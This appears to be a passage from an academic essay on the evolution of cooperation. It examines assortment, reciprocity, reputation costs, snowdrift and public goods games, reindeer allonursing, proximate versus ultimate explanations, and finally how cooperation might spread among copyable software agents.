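Checkers gain something from their own checks, since they avoid helping defectors. Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, studied a case in which an observer bears the cost of building and spreading another player's reputation. The observer gains nothing from doing so, because its own reputation depends only on how it treats its partners. Players who never report therefore do better than otherwise identical players who do, whatever the norm or the benefit of cooperation. Unlike checkers, reporters have no threshold above which they start to do better. Reporting disappears, and discriminators then have no reputations to act on.

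Suzuki and Kimura confirmed this in simulations of 200 individuals under image scoring, standing and stern judging. Without a reporting cost, cooperation became more common as the cost of helping fell or players had more encounters. A reporting cost of 1 per cent of the benefit of being helped was enough to prevent cooperation from evolving. They then added second observers, who could damage the reputation of anyone who failed to report. This worked only if second observers had no costs. Otherwise, the original problem recurred among the second observers, because those who didn't watch the first observers did better than those who did.

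In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) model discriminators who all use the same list of reputations, which exists only if some of them pay a fee k for it. In the basic model, discriminators who don't pay have the same reputations as those who do, so they earn k more. To remove this advantage, Sasaki and colleagues add a stage in which everyone can pay the fee before playing. The system marks anyone who doesn't pay as "nasty", and discriminators refuse to help nasty players, however well those players have treated others. With b = 1.5, c = 1, k = 0.3 and a 1 per cent chance of failing to help by mistake, about 61 per cent of all possible starting mixtures under simple standing lead to a population of paying discriminators.

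This solution depends on being able to identify non-payers with little effort. Sasaki and colleagues first assume the system never gets this wrong, but report that occasional errors don't change the main result. They leave open what happens if some discriminators pay the fee but continue to help non-payers with good reputations. When everyone pays, these more tolerant players earn as much as the others and can become common by chance.

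Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, consider a related arrangement in which organised monitors gather information and are funded by fees. Under both proposals, those who produce information profit from it, much as credit agencies do. Experiments with people also provide some evidence that the costs matter. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants shared less information about how others had treated them when sharing was more expensive, and also when they were competing with those they would have informed.

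### What explains the success of discriminators

Discriminators do better than defectors only if help is assorted, but the degree of assortment doesn't explain much. In the image-scoring example, all help after the first round goes from one discriminator to another, so comparing discriminators with defectors gives an r of 1. Simple standing also gives an r of 1, yet the amount of help halves every round under image scoring and stays the same under simple standing.

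A defender of the assortment account could reply that unconditional cooperators are the important rivals here. In the fourth round of that example, an unconditional cooperator receives 0.375 more acts of help than a discriminator and gives 0.875 more. Their ratio, 0.43, is greater than c/b, so Queller's rule correctly predicts that unconditional cooperators will spread at the discriminators' expense. But calculating those figures first requires working out who has a good reputation, which depends on the norm and on what the players know.

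The norm and the information players have are better candidates for causes, because changing either one alone changes the outcome. Replacing image scoring with simple standing keeps cooperation from collapsing, even though what players know stays the same. Stern judging is among the most successful norms when everyone agrees on reputations, but in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations it fails completely when players form their own opinions. Neither change affects who meets whom, because partners are always paired at random.

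This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't say where the norm comes from. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) points out that standard models assume a norm that everyone shares, although experiments show that people's norms differ. The explanation must also cover why people share information. Telling others about a defector at one's own expense is itself a form of help, and if it brings the reporter nothing in return, it can spread only if reporters benefit more than non-reporters from what other reporters pass on. Suzuki and Kimura suggest that this might happen if reporters were concentrated in the same groups or clustered on a network. They didn't test the idea, but if it is right, cooperation between strangers could still depend on assortment of partners among the people who keep track of reputations.

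## Cooperation without assortment: by-products, shared tasks and synergy

In most of the examples so far, helpers lost by helping, so help from others had to make up the loss. An act that benefits the individual performing it can spread without such help, even when individuals are paired at random and their partners benefit too. For example, a bird that drives a predator away from its own nest also makes nearby nests safer. Biologists call this by-product mutualism.

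Weak altruism works the same way, since contributing to a public good spreads in random groups whenever the contributor's own share, b/N, exceeds c. If "cooperation" means any behaviour that benefits others, this refutes the claim that cooperation always requires assortment.

The value of a contribution often depends on how many others contribute. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, describe a public goods game in which each further contribution adds less than the one before. The first food brought to a starving group may save lives, for instance, while the last may go uneaten. In random groups of five, with c = 1, the results are:

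| Total value of the first contribution | Value of each further contribution | A lone contributor gets back | The fifth contributor gets back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 90% of the one before | 2 | 1.31 | Everyone contributes |
| **10** | 80% of the one before | 2 | 0.82 | About 80% contribute |
| **4** | 80% of the one before | 0.8 | 0.33 | Nobody contributes |

Everyone contributes if even the fifth contributor gets back more than 1, and nobody does if a lone contributor gets back less than 1. In cases between these, contributing brings a net gain only when few others contribute, so contributors and defectors coexist.

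### The snowdrift game

The simplest game with this property involves two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each gains 3 if the road is cleared. Clearing it costs 2 in total, which the drivers share if both shovel. The row player earns:

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 2 | 1 |
| **Stay in the car** | 3 | 0 |

A driver does best by staying in the car if the other driver shovels, and by shovelling if the other doesn't. Doebeli and Hauert give the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to release food from their surroundings. A cell does best if others produce the enzyme, but if none do, it may have to produce its own to avoid starving.

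Suppose a share p of a well-mixed population shovels. Shovellers earn 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, on average, and the others earn 3p. These payoffs are equal when p is one half. Shovellers do better than the others below that share and worse above it, so the population settles at half shovellers. Everyone then earns 1.5 on average, although they would earn 2 if everyone shovelled. The game is still a social dilemma, but cooperation persists without assortment.

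Shovelling raises the shoveller's payoff by 1 if its partner stays in the car and lowers it by 1 if its partner shovels. If the partner shovels with probability p, the average effect is 1 − 2p. Shovelling is therefore weakly altruistic when shovellers are in the minority and strongly altruistic when they are in the majority.

Assortment can still increase cooperation in this game. If a fifth of encounters are with one's own type and the rest are random, the population settles at 75 per cent shovellers, and if the fraction is a third, everyone shovels.

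### Why clustering can reduce cooperation

Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that cooperation in the snowdrift game usually decreases when individuals interact only with their neighbours. They simulated the game on a grid, with neighbours also competing for places. Cooperation was more common than in a well-mixed population only if its cost was low relative to the benefit. At moderate costs it was less common, and at high enough costs it disappeared.

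The payoffs above show why. Suppose each individual has four neighbours and plays once with each. A lone cooperator earns an average of 1 per game and the defectors next to it earn 0.75, so it tends to spread. But a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.5, while a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1.25. Clusters of cooperators can therefore grow outwards in thin branches, but defectors do well in the gaps between the branches.

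Doebeli and Hauert contrast these branches with the compact clusters that cooperators form in the prisoner's dilemma. Branches have a longer boundary along which defectors can exploit cooperators. The result shows that living among neighbours doesn't always produce assortment, because the payoffs affect which patterns form. It doesn't show that assortment harms cooperation. Competition between neighbouring relatives may also play a part, but Doebeli and Hauert leave this open.

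Doebeli and Hauert also describe a version in which individuals can contribute any amount from 0 to 1. Each partner's payoff is a benefit that depends on the sum of their contributions, minus an amount that depends on its own contribution. In one of their examples, contributions evolve towards 0.6, at which point everyone's payoff is 3.024. An individual that contributes 0.5 or 0.7 when its partner contributes 0.6 gets slightly more, 3.026. Selection therefore favours contributions on either side of 0.6, and the population splits into large contributors and individuals that contribute little or nothing. They call this the "Tragedy of the Commune".

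They offered this game as a counterexample to Lehmann and Keller's classification, arguing that a net direct benefit doesn't determine whether selection favours cooperation. Lehmann and Keller replied that contributions increase only as long as contributing a little more gives the contributor a net gain, which is what they mean by a direct benefit. Their reply is convincing about what drives the increase, and it also explains why contributions can increase when partners are random.

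### Synergy

In the snowdrift game, two cooperators together gain less than the sum of their separate contributions. With synergy they gain more. Queller's rule covers both cases if one adds a term for joint cooperation:

Cov(G, P_O) × b + Cov(G, P_A × P_O) × s > Cov(G, P_A) × c.

Here s is the bonus each player receives when both help, and the product P_A × P_O is 1 if both help and 0 otherwise. If partners are random and everyone either always helps or never does, carriers of the helping gene have no more helpful partners than non-carriers, so the first term is zero. Carriers take part in joint cooperation with probability p, the share of helpers in the population, and non-carriers never do. The rule then becomes

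p × s > c.

In the donation game with b = 4, c = 1 and a bonus of s = 3, helping spreads without any assortment once more than a third of the population helps. But a lone helper among defectors gets no bonus and loses 1. Lehmann and Keller derive the same condition and conclude that synergistic helping needs relatedness to get started. A few helpers who meet their own type in a fraction r of their encounters spread if r × (b + s) > c. Here r must exceed 1/7, compared with 1/4 without the bonus.

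The same formula describes the snowdrift game if s is −2 and c is −1, where c is negative because a lone shoveller gains 1 from its own act. Shovelling then spreads if −2p > −1, that is, if p is less than one half. With diminishing returns like these, cooperation can start without assortment but may not become universal. Synergy makes cooperation hard to start but easier to maintain.

Fletcher and Doebeli argued that synergy also allows altruism to evolve without positive assortment. Lehmann and Keller agree that cooperation can evolve this way, but not altruism. If the bonus is 3 and half the population helps, a helper that stopped helping would save 1 but lose 1.5 on average. Helping therefore benefits the helper, even though the bonus also requires its partner's help. By this test, helping is strongly altruistic only when less than a third of the population helps, which is exactly when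 it declines among random partners.

The test depends on attributing the whole bonus to the helper's act, on the grounds that the bonus disappears if the helper withdraws. But it also disappears if the partner withdraws, so one could equally attribute it to the partner. The choice is one of accounting, like the choice to count tit-for-tat's advantage as either assortment or synergy.

### The option to stay out

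Contributing to a public goods game can also become worthwhile when some individuals stay out, because the groups that play are then smaller. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models a large population of cooperators, defectors and "loners", who refuse to play and receive a small fixed payoff instead. Players have no memory, can't identify defectors and can't choose their companions.

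Suppose that the game invites five individuals at random, that each contribution of 1 is tripled and shared equally among those who take part, and that loners earn 1. Anyone who turns up alone also earns 1. If half the population are loners, a player willing to take part faces these prospects:

| Number taking part | Probability | Effect of contributing on the contributor's own payoff |
|---|---|---|
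| **1** | 6% | No game |
| **2** | 25% | +0.5 |
| **3** | 38% | 0 |
| **4** | 25% | −0.25 |
| **5** | 6% | −0.4 |

Contributing raises contributors' payoff by about 0.04 on average. If only a fifth of the population are loners, groups are larger, and contributing lowers their payoff by 0.25. The average effect becomes positive once loners make up more than about 46 per cent of the population. Contributors then earn more than defectors on average, even though defectors still do better within every mixed group.

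The population therefore cycles. Defectors spread when most individuals contribute, loners spread when most defect, and contributors spread when most stay out. Doebeli and Hauert report that these cycles have occurred in experiments with people.

Cooperation keeps returning without assortment, but the benefits are modest. In the basic model, the average payoff over time equals the loners' income, so the population does no better than if the public good had never existed. It still does better than a population of defectors who can't opt out, since they earn nothing. If contributions are multiplied by two or less, instead of by three, cooperation appears only in brief bursts between long periods dominated by loners.

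In this model, contributors increase relative to defectors only when contributing benefits the contributor on average, which makes it weakly altruistic. The loners change the average group size, which determines whether contributing is weakly or strongly altruistic. Like the snowdrift game, then, the model does not show that strong altruism can spread without assortment.

### When defection is costly too

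*Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* (Doncaster, Jackson and Watson, 2013) poses a more direct challenge. Doncaster and colleagues point out that models of altruism usually give two defectors a payoff of zero, as if they had never met. In a crowded environment, defectors compete with each other, which lowers their fitness by an amount Doncaster and colleagues call d.

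They distinguish two kinds of competition. In one, each defector bears the cost of its own behaviour, for example by retreating from a conflict. Helping can then invade if

rb > c − d.

Suppose that b and c are both 0.4. If competition does no harm (d = 0), even clones, with an r of 1, would only break even by helping each other. If d is 0.3, r need only exceed 0.25, and as d approaches 0.4, the required r approaches zero. In the other kind of competition, each defector harms its partner, for example by intruding on its territory. Helping then also spares the partner a loss of d, so the condition is r(b + d) > c. With d at 0.3 again, r must exceed about 0.57.

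The first result depends on measuring the helper's cost against having no interaction, which gives a cost of 0.4. But a defector in the same situation loses 0.3, so helping instead of defecting has a cost of only 0.1. With that cost and a benefit of 0.4, the ordinary version of Hamilton's rule also requires r to exceed 1/4.

Doncaster and colleagues acknowledge that separating the costs of competition from those of altruism would restore the ordinary rule. They prefer not to because they doubt that biologists can separate these costs, and because c is the loss an observer would see. This is a reasonable point about measurement. But selection depends on how helpers do relative to defectors, and Doncaster and colleagues say that avoiding interaction isn't an option in these environments.

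In Doncaster and colleagues' model, helping is strongly altruistic as long as d is less than c, but it then needs some positive assortment. If d exceeds c, helping can persist without assortment, but it is no longer strongly altruistic, because an individual in a population of defectors gains by helping instead of defecting. Doncaster and colleagues don't call this altruism either, and describe the recipient as a parasite and the helper as its host. Competition in their model can therefore greatly reduce the fitness an altruist loses by helping, but altruism still needs some assortment.

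### Drift when nutrients are scarce

In *The role of the ecological scaffold*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) propose that altruism can become established by drift, meaning random changes in how common a trait is. They simulate microbes that live in separate groups. Producers release a substance that lowers the death rate of everyone in the group, but take up nutrients 2 per cent more slowly than non-producers.

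A single producer appears in a group of non-producers. When 50 units of nutrient arrive per generation, its descendants take over the group with probability 0.00004, compared with 0.006 if producers reproduced as well as non-producers. When 5 units arrive, groups are much smaller and chance matters more, so the probabilities are 0.044 and 0.058. Selection within the group still works against producers, but only slightly.

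Migration can then spread producers to other groups. At the lower nutrient supply, a group of producers contains about 100 cells and a group of non-producers about 16. If a quarter of a producer group moves into a non-producer group, the migrants make up about 60 per cent of the mixed group and take it over with a probability of 0.52. When non-producers move into a producer group, they make up only 4 per cent of the mixed group and take it over with a probability of 0.07.

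In one set of simulations, 49 groups started without any producers and exchanged migrants at random every 100 generations. After 20,000 generations, producers made up more than 95 per cent of all cells in 28 of 100 runs, compared with 58 of 100 runs when all the cells were instead pooled and randomly redistributed every 100 generations.

According to Jones and colleagues' analysis, this isn't strong altruism either. Altruism is strong in their model if a non-producer would lose fitness by becoming a producer. This is true when 50 units of nutrient arrive, and at that level producers always died out under both random migration and pooling. When 5 units arrive, a non-producer would gain by switching, because it benefits more from its own effect on a small group's death rate than it loses by giving up nutrients. Jones and colleagues therefore call altruism under scarcity "effectively weak".

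The model also involves assortment. Drift quickly leaves most groups with only one type, so producers live mostly with other producers even though migration is random. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one could attribute the spread of producers between groups to selection, because groups of producers are larger and send out more migrants. The takeover of a single group depends most clearly on drift, but the assortment account is about what selection can favour. Drift can sometimes establish any mildly harmful trait, whether or not it helps others.

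### Restricting the claim to strong altruism

A defender of the assortment account can reply that it was meant to cover only strong altruism. Fletcher and Zwick do apply their requirement to "self-sacrificing traits", although they use "cooperation" and "altruism" as synonyms. Doebeli and Hauert first write that any mechanism promoting cooperation must make cooperators help each other more often than expected by chance, but later say that cooperation in the snowdrift game doesn't depend on this. The two statements are consistent if the first applies only to games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which defection is always the better choice.

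This reply answers all the counterexamples in this section, but it makes the claim much less general. The claim no longer covers the snowdrift game, one of the two games that Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, call the most promising metaphors for studying cooperation. Nowak's list has a similar limit, since he counts something as a mechanism only if it stops defection from dominating, and defection doesn't dominate in the snowdrift game.

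The restricted claim is also harder to apply, because the same act can be weakly altruistic in one population and strongly altruistic in another. Shovelling switches between the two when half the population shovels, and contributing to a public good does so when enough individuals stay out. Whether a cooperative behaviour needs assortment therefore also depends on how common it is and what the alternatives are.

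Reciprocity also poses a problem for the restricted claim. Where tit-for-tat is common, opening with help raises a player's payoff over the whole encounter. If "strong altruism" means a loss over a lifetime, the restricted claim no longer covers this help, or much of the cooperation that depends on reputation and partner choice. To include reciprocity, a defender of the claim has to count the loss from each act without the help it later brings in return. The claim that all cooperation depends on assortment then applies only to acts that bring a loss when considered one at a time.

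## How a behaviour works and why it evolved: two questions often confused

"Reciprocity" can mean a rule that an animal follows, such as helping those that have helped it, or the reason selection favoured that rule, such as the help it brings in return. A proximate explanation is about how an individual comes to act, and an ultimate explanation is about why the behaviour evolved.

The biologist Ernst Mayr made this distinction standard in 1961. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) describes his main example, bird migration. Changes in day length affect hormones in a bird's brain, which helps to explain how it times its departure. The ultimate explanation for why birds migrate at all is that migrating gave their ancestors an advantage. The two explanations answer different questions, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

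The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the subject further, into four questions. Suppose a reindeer mother lets another mother's calf suckle. The answers below are invented, but they show what each question asks:

| Question | Type | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Proximate | She recognises the calf's mother, who nursed her own calf three weeks ago |
| **Development** | Proximate | She has learned to tell the other mothers in the herd apart |
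| **Survival value** | Ultimate | Mothers that exchanged milk raised more surviving calves |
| **Evolutionary history** | Ultimate | Her ancestors could already recognise their own calves, and this ability later extended to other animals |

### One rule, several causes

Lists of mechanisms for cooperation often mix the two types of explanation. "Help those who helped you" is a decision rule, while kin selection is a process that makes some genes more common than others. They aren't alternatives, because kin selection can help maintain the rule.

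Tit-for-tat shows how. Suppose that b = 4 and c = 1, that nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, and that a few individuals always defect. In some populations, part of each individual's encounters are with relatives that use the same strategy, and the rest are random. The average payoffs per encounter are:

| Chance of another round | Encounters with such relatives | Tit-for-tat player earns | Rare defector earns |
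|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | None | 30 | 4 |
| **0.2** | None | 3.75 | 4 |
| **0.2** | 10% | 3.75 | 3.6 |

In the first population, repetition alone keeps defectors out. In the second, encounters are too short for that. They are just as short in the third, but defectors do worse there because they sometimes meet defecting relatives. Relatedness alone wouldn't be enough in the third population either, since unconditional helping needs more than a quarter of encounters to be with relatives. The rule survives there only because repetition and relatedness act together, yet an observer would see the same behaviour in the first and third populations.

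One selective cause can also favour several rules. Kin selection can favour helping only recognised relatives, or helping every neighbour if relatives tend to live nearby. Reciprocity can follow different rules too, and *Symmetry-based reciprocity* discusses three proposals. In calculated reciprocity, animals keep track of help given and received. In attitudinal reciprocity, they respond to how friendly a partner has recently been. In symmetry-based reciprocity, help is balanced because both partners respond to something they share, such as the time they spend together.

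Lehmann and Keller's classification by fitness benefits avoids mixing the two questions because it covers only the reasons selection favours a behaviour. Nowak's list is harder to place. His condition for direct reciprocity concerns selection, but the name describes how players behave, and "network reciprocity" is named for the structure of the population.

### Reindeer mothers that nurse others' calves

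*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues, 2023) tested three decision rules in a semi-domesticated reindeer herd in northern Finland. Under direct reciprocity, a mother nurses the calves of mothers that nursed hers. Under generalized reciprocity, she nurses any mother's calf after any mother has nursed hers. Under kin discrimination, she prefers the calves of relatives.

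Producing milk takes a lot of energy, so nursing another mother's calf could reduce a mother's own reproductive success. In 2012, observers watched 25 mothers and their calves on 65 days and recorded 1,383 occasions when a calf suckled from a mother other than its own for at least five seconds. In 2013, they watched two groups of eight mothers on 25 days, one chosen for high relatedness and the other for low. They recorded 113 occasions in the high-relatedness group and 48 in the low-relatedness group. Genetic tests provided estimates of relatedness for every pair.

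The 2012 data support direct reciprocity. For each additional time a mother received help from a partner, she gave that partner about 5 per cent more help. In the fitted model, a mother helped once by a partner gave help 2.6 times, and one helped ten times gave it 4.1 times.

Engelhardt and colleagues found no such relationship in either group in 2013, but their results are too imprecise to count against it. The range of plausible effects in each group includes the 5 per cent increase found in 2012. Mothers took 19 days on average to return help to the same partner, so 25 days of observation would also have missed many returns.

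The support for generalized reciprocity is weaker. Mothers that received more help overall also gave more, but only 0.4 per cent more for each additional time they were helped. Engelhardt and colleagues also predicted that mothers would pass help on to anyone sooner than they would return it to a particular partner, and the average delays were 1.1 and 19.4 days respectively. But this difference would arise even if mothers ignored how others had treated them. A mother that nursed 24 other mothers' calves at random would take about 24 times as long, on average, to nurse one particular calf as to nurse any of them.

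Relatedness had no detectable effect on how much help mothers gave. This is weak evidence against kin discrimination, because few of the mothers were closely related. Average relatedness in the two 2013 groups differed by less than 0.05, although the groups were at the extremes of relatedness available in the herd. The 2012 estimate is compatible with half-sisters giving each other between a fifth less and a half more help than unrelated mothers did.

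The study compared how often each mother helped a partner with how often that partner helped her. It didn't manipulate who received help first, so symmetry-based reciprocity could produce the same pattern. Mothers that graze near each other, for example, might nurse each other's calves more often without remembering any earlier help. Calves also steal milk, so some of the nursing may not have been help.

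Even a clear result about the rule wouldn't explain why it evolved. Engelhardt and colleagues didn't measure how nursing affected the mothers' lifetime reproduction, and they note that nobody has shown that exchanging milk leaves mothers better off. A lack of kin discrimination wouldn't rule out kin selection, which can also favour indiscriminate help. Their point that reindeer mothers rarely associate with relatives is a better reason to doubt that kin selection is important here. But the herd's owners decide the size of groups and where they roam, and the populations in which the behaviour evolved may have been different.

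The same caution applies to *Further behavioural parameters support reciprocity and milk theft*, a study of captive giraffes. Females nursed others' calves more often when they were more closely related, but a statistical comparison favoured reciprocity as the explanation. That comparison shows which factor better predicts who nurses whom, which needn't be the factor selection acted on.

### The dispute over strong reciprocity

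Research on strong reciprocity in people has produced a sharper dispute about the two types of explanation. Strong reciprocity is a readiness to reward those who follow social norms and punish those who break them, at one's own expense and without expecting anything in return. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, describes the best-known evidence, a public goods experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of those who hadn't contributed, with no monetary gain to themselves, and about 84 per cent did so at least once. Contributions rose over time, whereas they usually fall when punishment is impossible.

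West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011) argue in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* that work on strong reciprocity "mixes up two different questions (how and why)" (quoted by Laland and colleagues). Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) make the same criticism in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. A readiness to punish may lead people to contribute in an experiment, but that doesn't explain why the readiness evolved.

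The critics are right about what a motive can explain, but Vromen doubts that the researchers made the mistake. In one passage that the critics cite, the question is why people punish at their own expense, and the answer is that they enjoy it. Vromen points out that a "why" question can also be about motives. The passage comes from a paper that used brain scans to look for a motive and referred readers to other work for evolutionary models. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, also treat strong reciprocity as something that needs an evolutionary explanation. They argue that kin selection, reciprocal altruism and indirect reciprocity don't provide a satisfactory one.

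The wording in this field can be confusing, however. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, introduces strong and weak reciprocity as two proposed mechanisms "that may explain the evolution of human sociality". Vromen concedes that advocates of strong reciprocity aren't always consistent either. He points out that they often make the opposite mistake, describing reciprocal altruism as if it required people to help for selfish reasons. Reciprocal altruism is the theory that selection favours help because others return it. Robert Trivers, who proposed it in 1971, suggested that gratitude, generosity and moral anger could also produce the behaviour.

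A grateful person may return a favour without considering the future, even if gratitude evolved because it helped people to keep useful partners. So reciprocal altruism could still explain why helping evolved, even though people help without expecting a return. Fehr and Henrich's objection is stronger, because their evidence comes from anonymous, one-off encounters, where helpers in fact get no return. In their view, the older theories can explain such help only as a maladaptation, for example as a habit carried over from repeated encounters.

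### When learning changes selection

Laland and colleagues defend the work on strong reciprocity differently. They accept that proximate and ultimate explanations are compatible, but they argue that an ultimate explanation can also include proximate processes. Peacocks' tails, for example, evolved partly because peahens preferred them. The peahens' inherited tendencies and experience are the proximate explanation for their choices, but those choices also determined which males reproduced.

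Learning can have a similar effect in humans. Vromen describes how it might have favoured cooperation. People learn a norm from one another, then exclude those who break it from shared food and from finding mates. People who adopt norms more easily then have more children, so genes that make this easier become more common. In this account, imitation and punishment are part of the reason the genes spread. Whether human history followed this path is less certain, and Lehmann and Keller are among those who doubt that culture made conditions favourable for strong reciprocity.

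Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism, and that an ultimate explanation has to show how a behaviour affects inclusive fitness. Vromen thinks this disagreement is largely about where an explanation should begin. One can start with a society that already punishes offenders and ask which genes spread in it, or go back further and explain how the society came to punish them. The facts may be the same in both versions. He favours including the earlier stage if learning greatly affected what evolved later. This is reasonable, because leaving that stage out would hide an important cause.

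Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. For Laland and colleagues, a behaviour can evolve because people copy it, even if it doesn't help anyone have more offspring. If generous people have fewer children than others but attract more imitators, genes for generosity would need assortment to spread, but the custom of generosity might not. Anyone who claims that help requires assortment when it reduces the helper's success therefore needs to specify whether success means having offspring or attracting imitators.

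### Where assortment fits in

Assortment of help is a statistical pattern in a population, not a rule that any individual follows, so it can't be seen in one individual's behaviour. It also isn't a full history of selection, because it doesn't show how recognition, memory or helping first arose.

Laland and colleagues point out that a correlation leaves its causes unresolved, but that researchers can sometimes distinguish between causal explanations using observations alone. Take two populations with ten-round encounters. In one, unconditional helpers often meet because relatives live close together. In the other, tit-for-tat players meet partners at random. Carriers of the helping strategy receive more help than defectors in both. The difference appears if one looks only at individuals whose partner carries the helping strategy:

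| Partner's strategy | Help a carrier receives | Help a defector receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional helping** | 10 acts | 10 acts |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 acts | 1 act |

When carriers and non-carriers have the same partners, carriers that help unconditionally have no advantage, so the extra help they receive comes from whom they meet. Carriers that play tit-for-tat still have an advantage, so it comes from how their partners respond to them.

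A decision rule can't reduce to assortment, because the rule describes how a behaviour works and assortment explains why it evolved. If every reindeer mother returned help, there would be no non-carriers to compare with carriers, but each mother would still be following the rule. This doesn't affect the claim that selection can't favour costly help without assortment, because that claim applies whatever rule produces the help. Nor does it affect the use of assortment as a method of accounting.

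Assortment may still cause cooperation to spread, but that explanation has to allow for the effect of the players' decision rules. The rule that tit-for-tat players follow is part of the proximate explanation of each act. It is also part of the ultimate explanation, because it produces the assortment of help.

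## Agents that can be copied: reproduction, memory and stable identity

Most of the models so far describe animals or people, which have one body each, a limited memory and an identity that is hard to change. Software agents, meaning programs that act on someone's behalf, can differ in all three respects. An operator can run a thousand copies of one program, erase its memory or restart it under a new name. Whether a mechanism still supports cooperation among such agents depends on what it needs:

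| Mechanism | Inheritance | Recognising the partner | Record of past acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | Needed, because common ancestry makes partners alike | Not needed if relatives stay close together | Not needed |
| **Network reciprocity** | Needed, because clusters form when strategies spread to neighbours | Not needed, because cooperators help every neighbour | Not needed |
| **Group selection** | Needed, because new groups must resemble the old ones | Not needed, because help goes to the whole group | Not needed |
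| **Direct reciprocity** | Needed for the strategy to spread, but not to keep two players cooperating | Needed, so that the response reaches the right partner | Needed, but the partner's last move can be enough |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | As for direct reciprocity | Needed, because a reputation must belong to someone | Needed, and other players must have access to it |
| **Leaving bad partners** | Needed for the strategy to spread | Needed only while a partnership lasts | Only the current partner's last move |
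| **By-products and synergy** | Needed for the behaviour to spread | Not needed | Not needed |

"Inheritance" here means only that strategies pass from one individual to another with some variation. This can happen through genes, imitation or the copying of programs.

### Transmission without reproduction

In *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (2021), Cohen and colleagues model a large population in which individuals also learn from others who aren't their parents. Each generation goes through three steps:

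1. The young take their strategy from their parent with probability v, and otherwise from a random adult of the parent's generation.
2. They pair up at random and play the donation game once.
3. Each may then copy someone of its own generation. With probability α this is the partner it has just played with, and otherwise it is a random individual. The attempt succeeds with probability T.

Those with higher payoffs then have more offspring. Partners are random and never meet again, yet cooperation spreads if

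c < b × αT/(1 − T).

To see why, suppose there is a single cooperator among defectors, with b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. Everyone has a baseline of one offspring, and each individual copies its game partner with probability T = 0.3. The cooperator's fitness falls to 0.9, and it remains a cooperator with probability 0.7. Its partner's fitness rises to 1.4, and the partner becomes a cooperator with probability 0.3. The expected number of offspring with a cooperating parent is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 1.05, which is more than one, so cooperation increases.

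By the time individuals reproduce, cooperators have received more help than expected by chance, because some recipients of help have become cooperators. The term αT/(1 − T), which Cohen and colleagues call cultural relatedness or cultural assortment, replaces r in Hamilton's rule. Unlike the probability of sharing a gene by descent, it can exceed 1. If individuals always copy from their partners, it does so when T is above one half.

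Living among neighbours can produce the same link between playing and copying. On a grid where each individual has eight neighbours and picks one at random for each activity, α is 1/8. If the benefit is four times the cost, T must exceed two thirds. Simulations on this grid agreed well with the formula, even when offspring could settle anywhere.

The likeness to Hamilton's rule disappears if one strategy is easier to pick up than the other. Write T_C for the probability that an attempt to copy a cooperator succeeds, and T_D for the same probability with a defector. Rare cooperators then increase if

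c × v(1 − T_D) < b × vαT_C + (T_C − T_D).

The last term doesn't depend on how much helping benefits others. If nobody preferentially copies game partners (α = 0), everyone initially copies a parent (v = 1), and T_C is 0.5 and T_D is 0.4, helping spreads when it lowers the helper's payoff by less than about 0.17, even if it benefits nobody. It spreads without assortment of help, despite reducing its carriers' fitness, because people adopt it more readily than not helping. If v is 0, payoffs have no effect, and the strategy that people copy more easily wins.

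Selection can also weaken the link between playing and copying. Cohen and colleagues found that when cooperators and defectors coexist, selection favours individuals that copy their partners less often. A cooperator that copies a defecting partner has already put itself at a disadvantage by helping, and now gives up its own strategy as well. As α falls, the share of cooperators falls too, eventually to zero.

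Copying errors also make it harder for altruism to spread. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1985 model of help between siblings in which offspring acquire altruism culturally with fidelity φ. Help spreads if c < bφ − (1 − φ)/φ. With b = 0.4, the cost must be below 0.4 if copying is perfect, but below 0.25 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Programs have an advantage because computers can copy them almost without error.

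### When someone else chooses what to copy

Animals with high payoffs leave more offspring, but a program usually spreads because a developer or a user chooses it. What spreads then depends on how well a program does by the chooser's standard, which needn't be its own payoff in the game. A simple calculation, not taken from a published model, shows how much this matters. Programs meet at random to play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, and a share p of them cooperate:

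| What the chooser rewards | Cooperator's average score | Defector's average score | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The program's own payoff** | 4p − 1 | 4p | Defection |
| **The joint payoff of the pair** | 3p + 3 | 3p | Cooperation |
| **Something unrelated to the game** | Equal | Equal | Neither, except by chance |

Users who each want the best result for themselves reward a program's own payoff, which recreates the original problem. A company that runs both programs in a pair has a reason to reward their joint payoff, because it bears all the costs and gets all the benefits. A user who picks a program for its writing style may unknowingly spread a habit of helping or defecting, because the choice doesn't depend on payoffs, much as payoffs make no difference in Cohen and colleagues' model when v is 0.

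When the chooser rewards joint payoffs, cooperation spreads even though both types receive the same amount of help. This is a counterexample to the assortment account if costs are measured in payoffs, but not if they are measured in copies, because each act of help adds 3 to the helper's own score and so leads to more copies of the helper.

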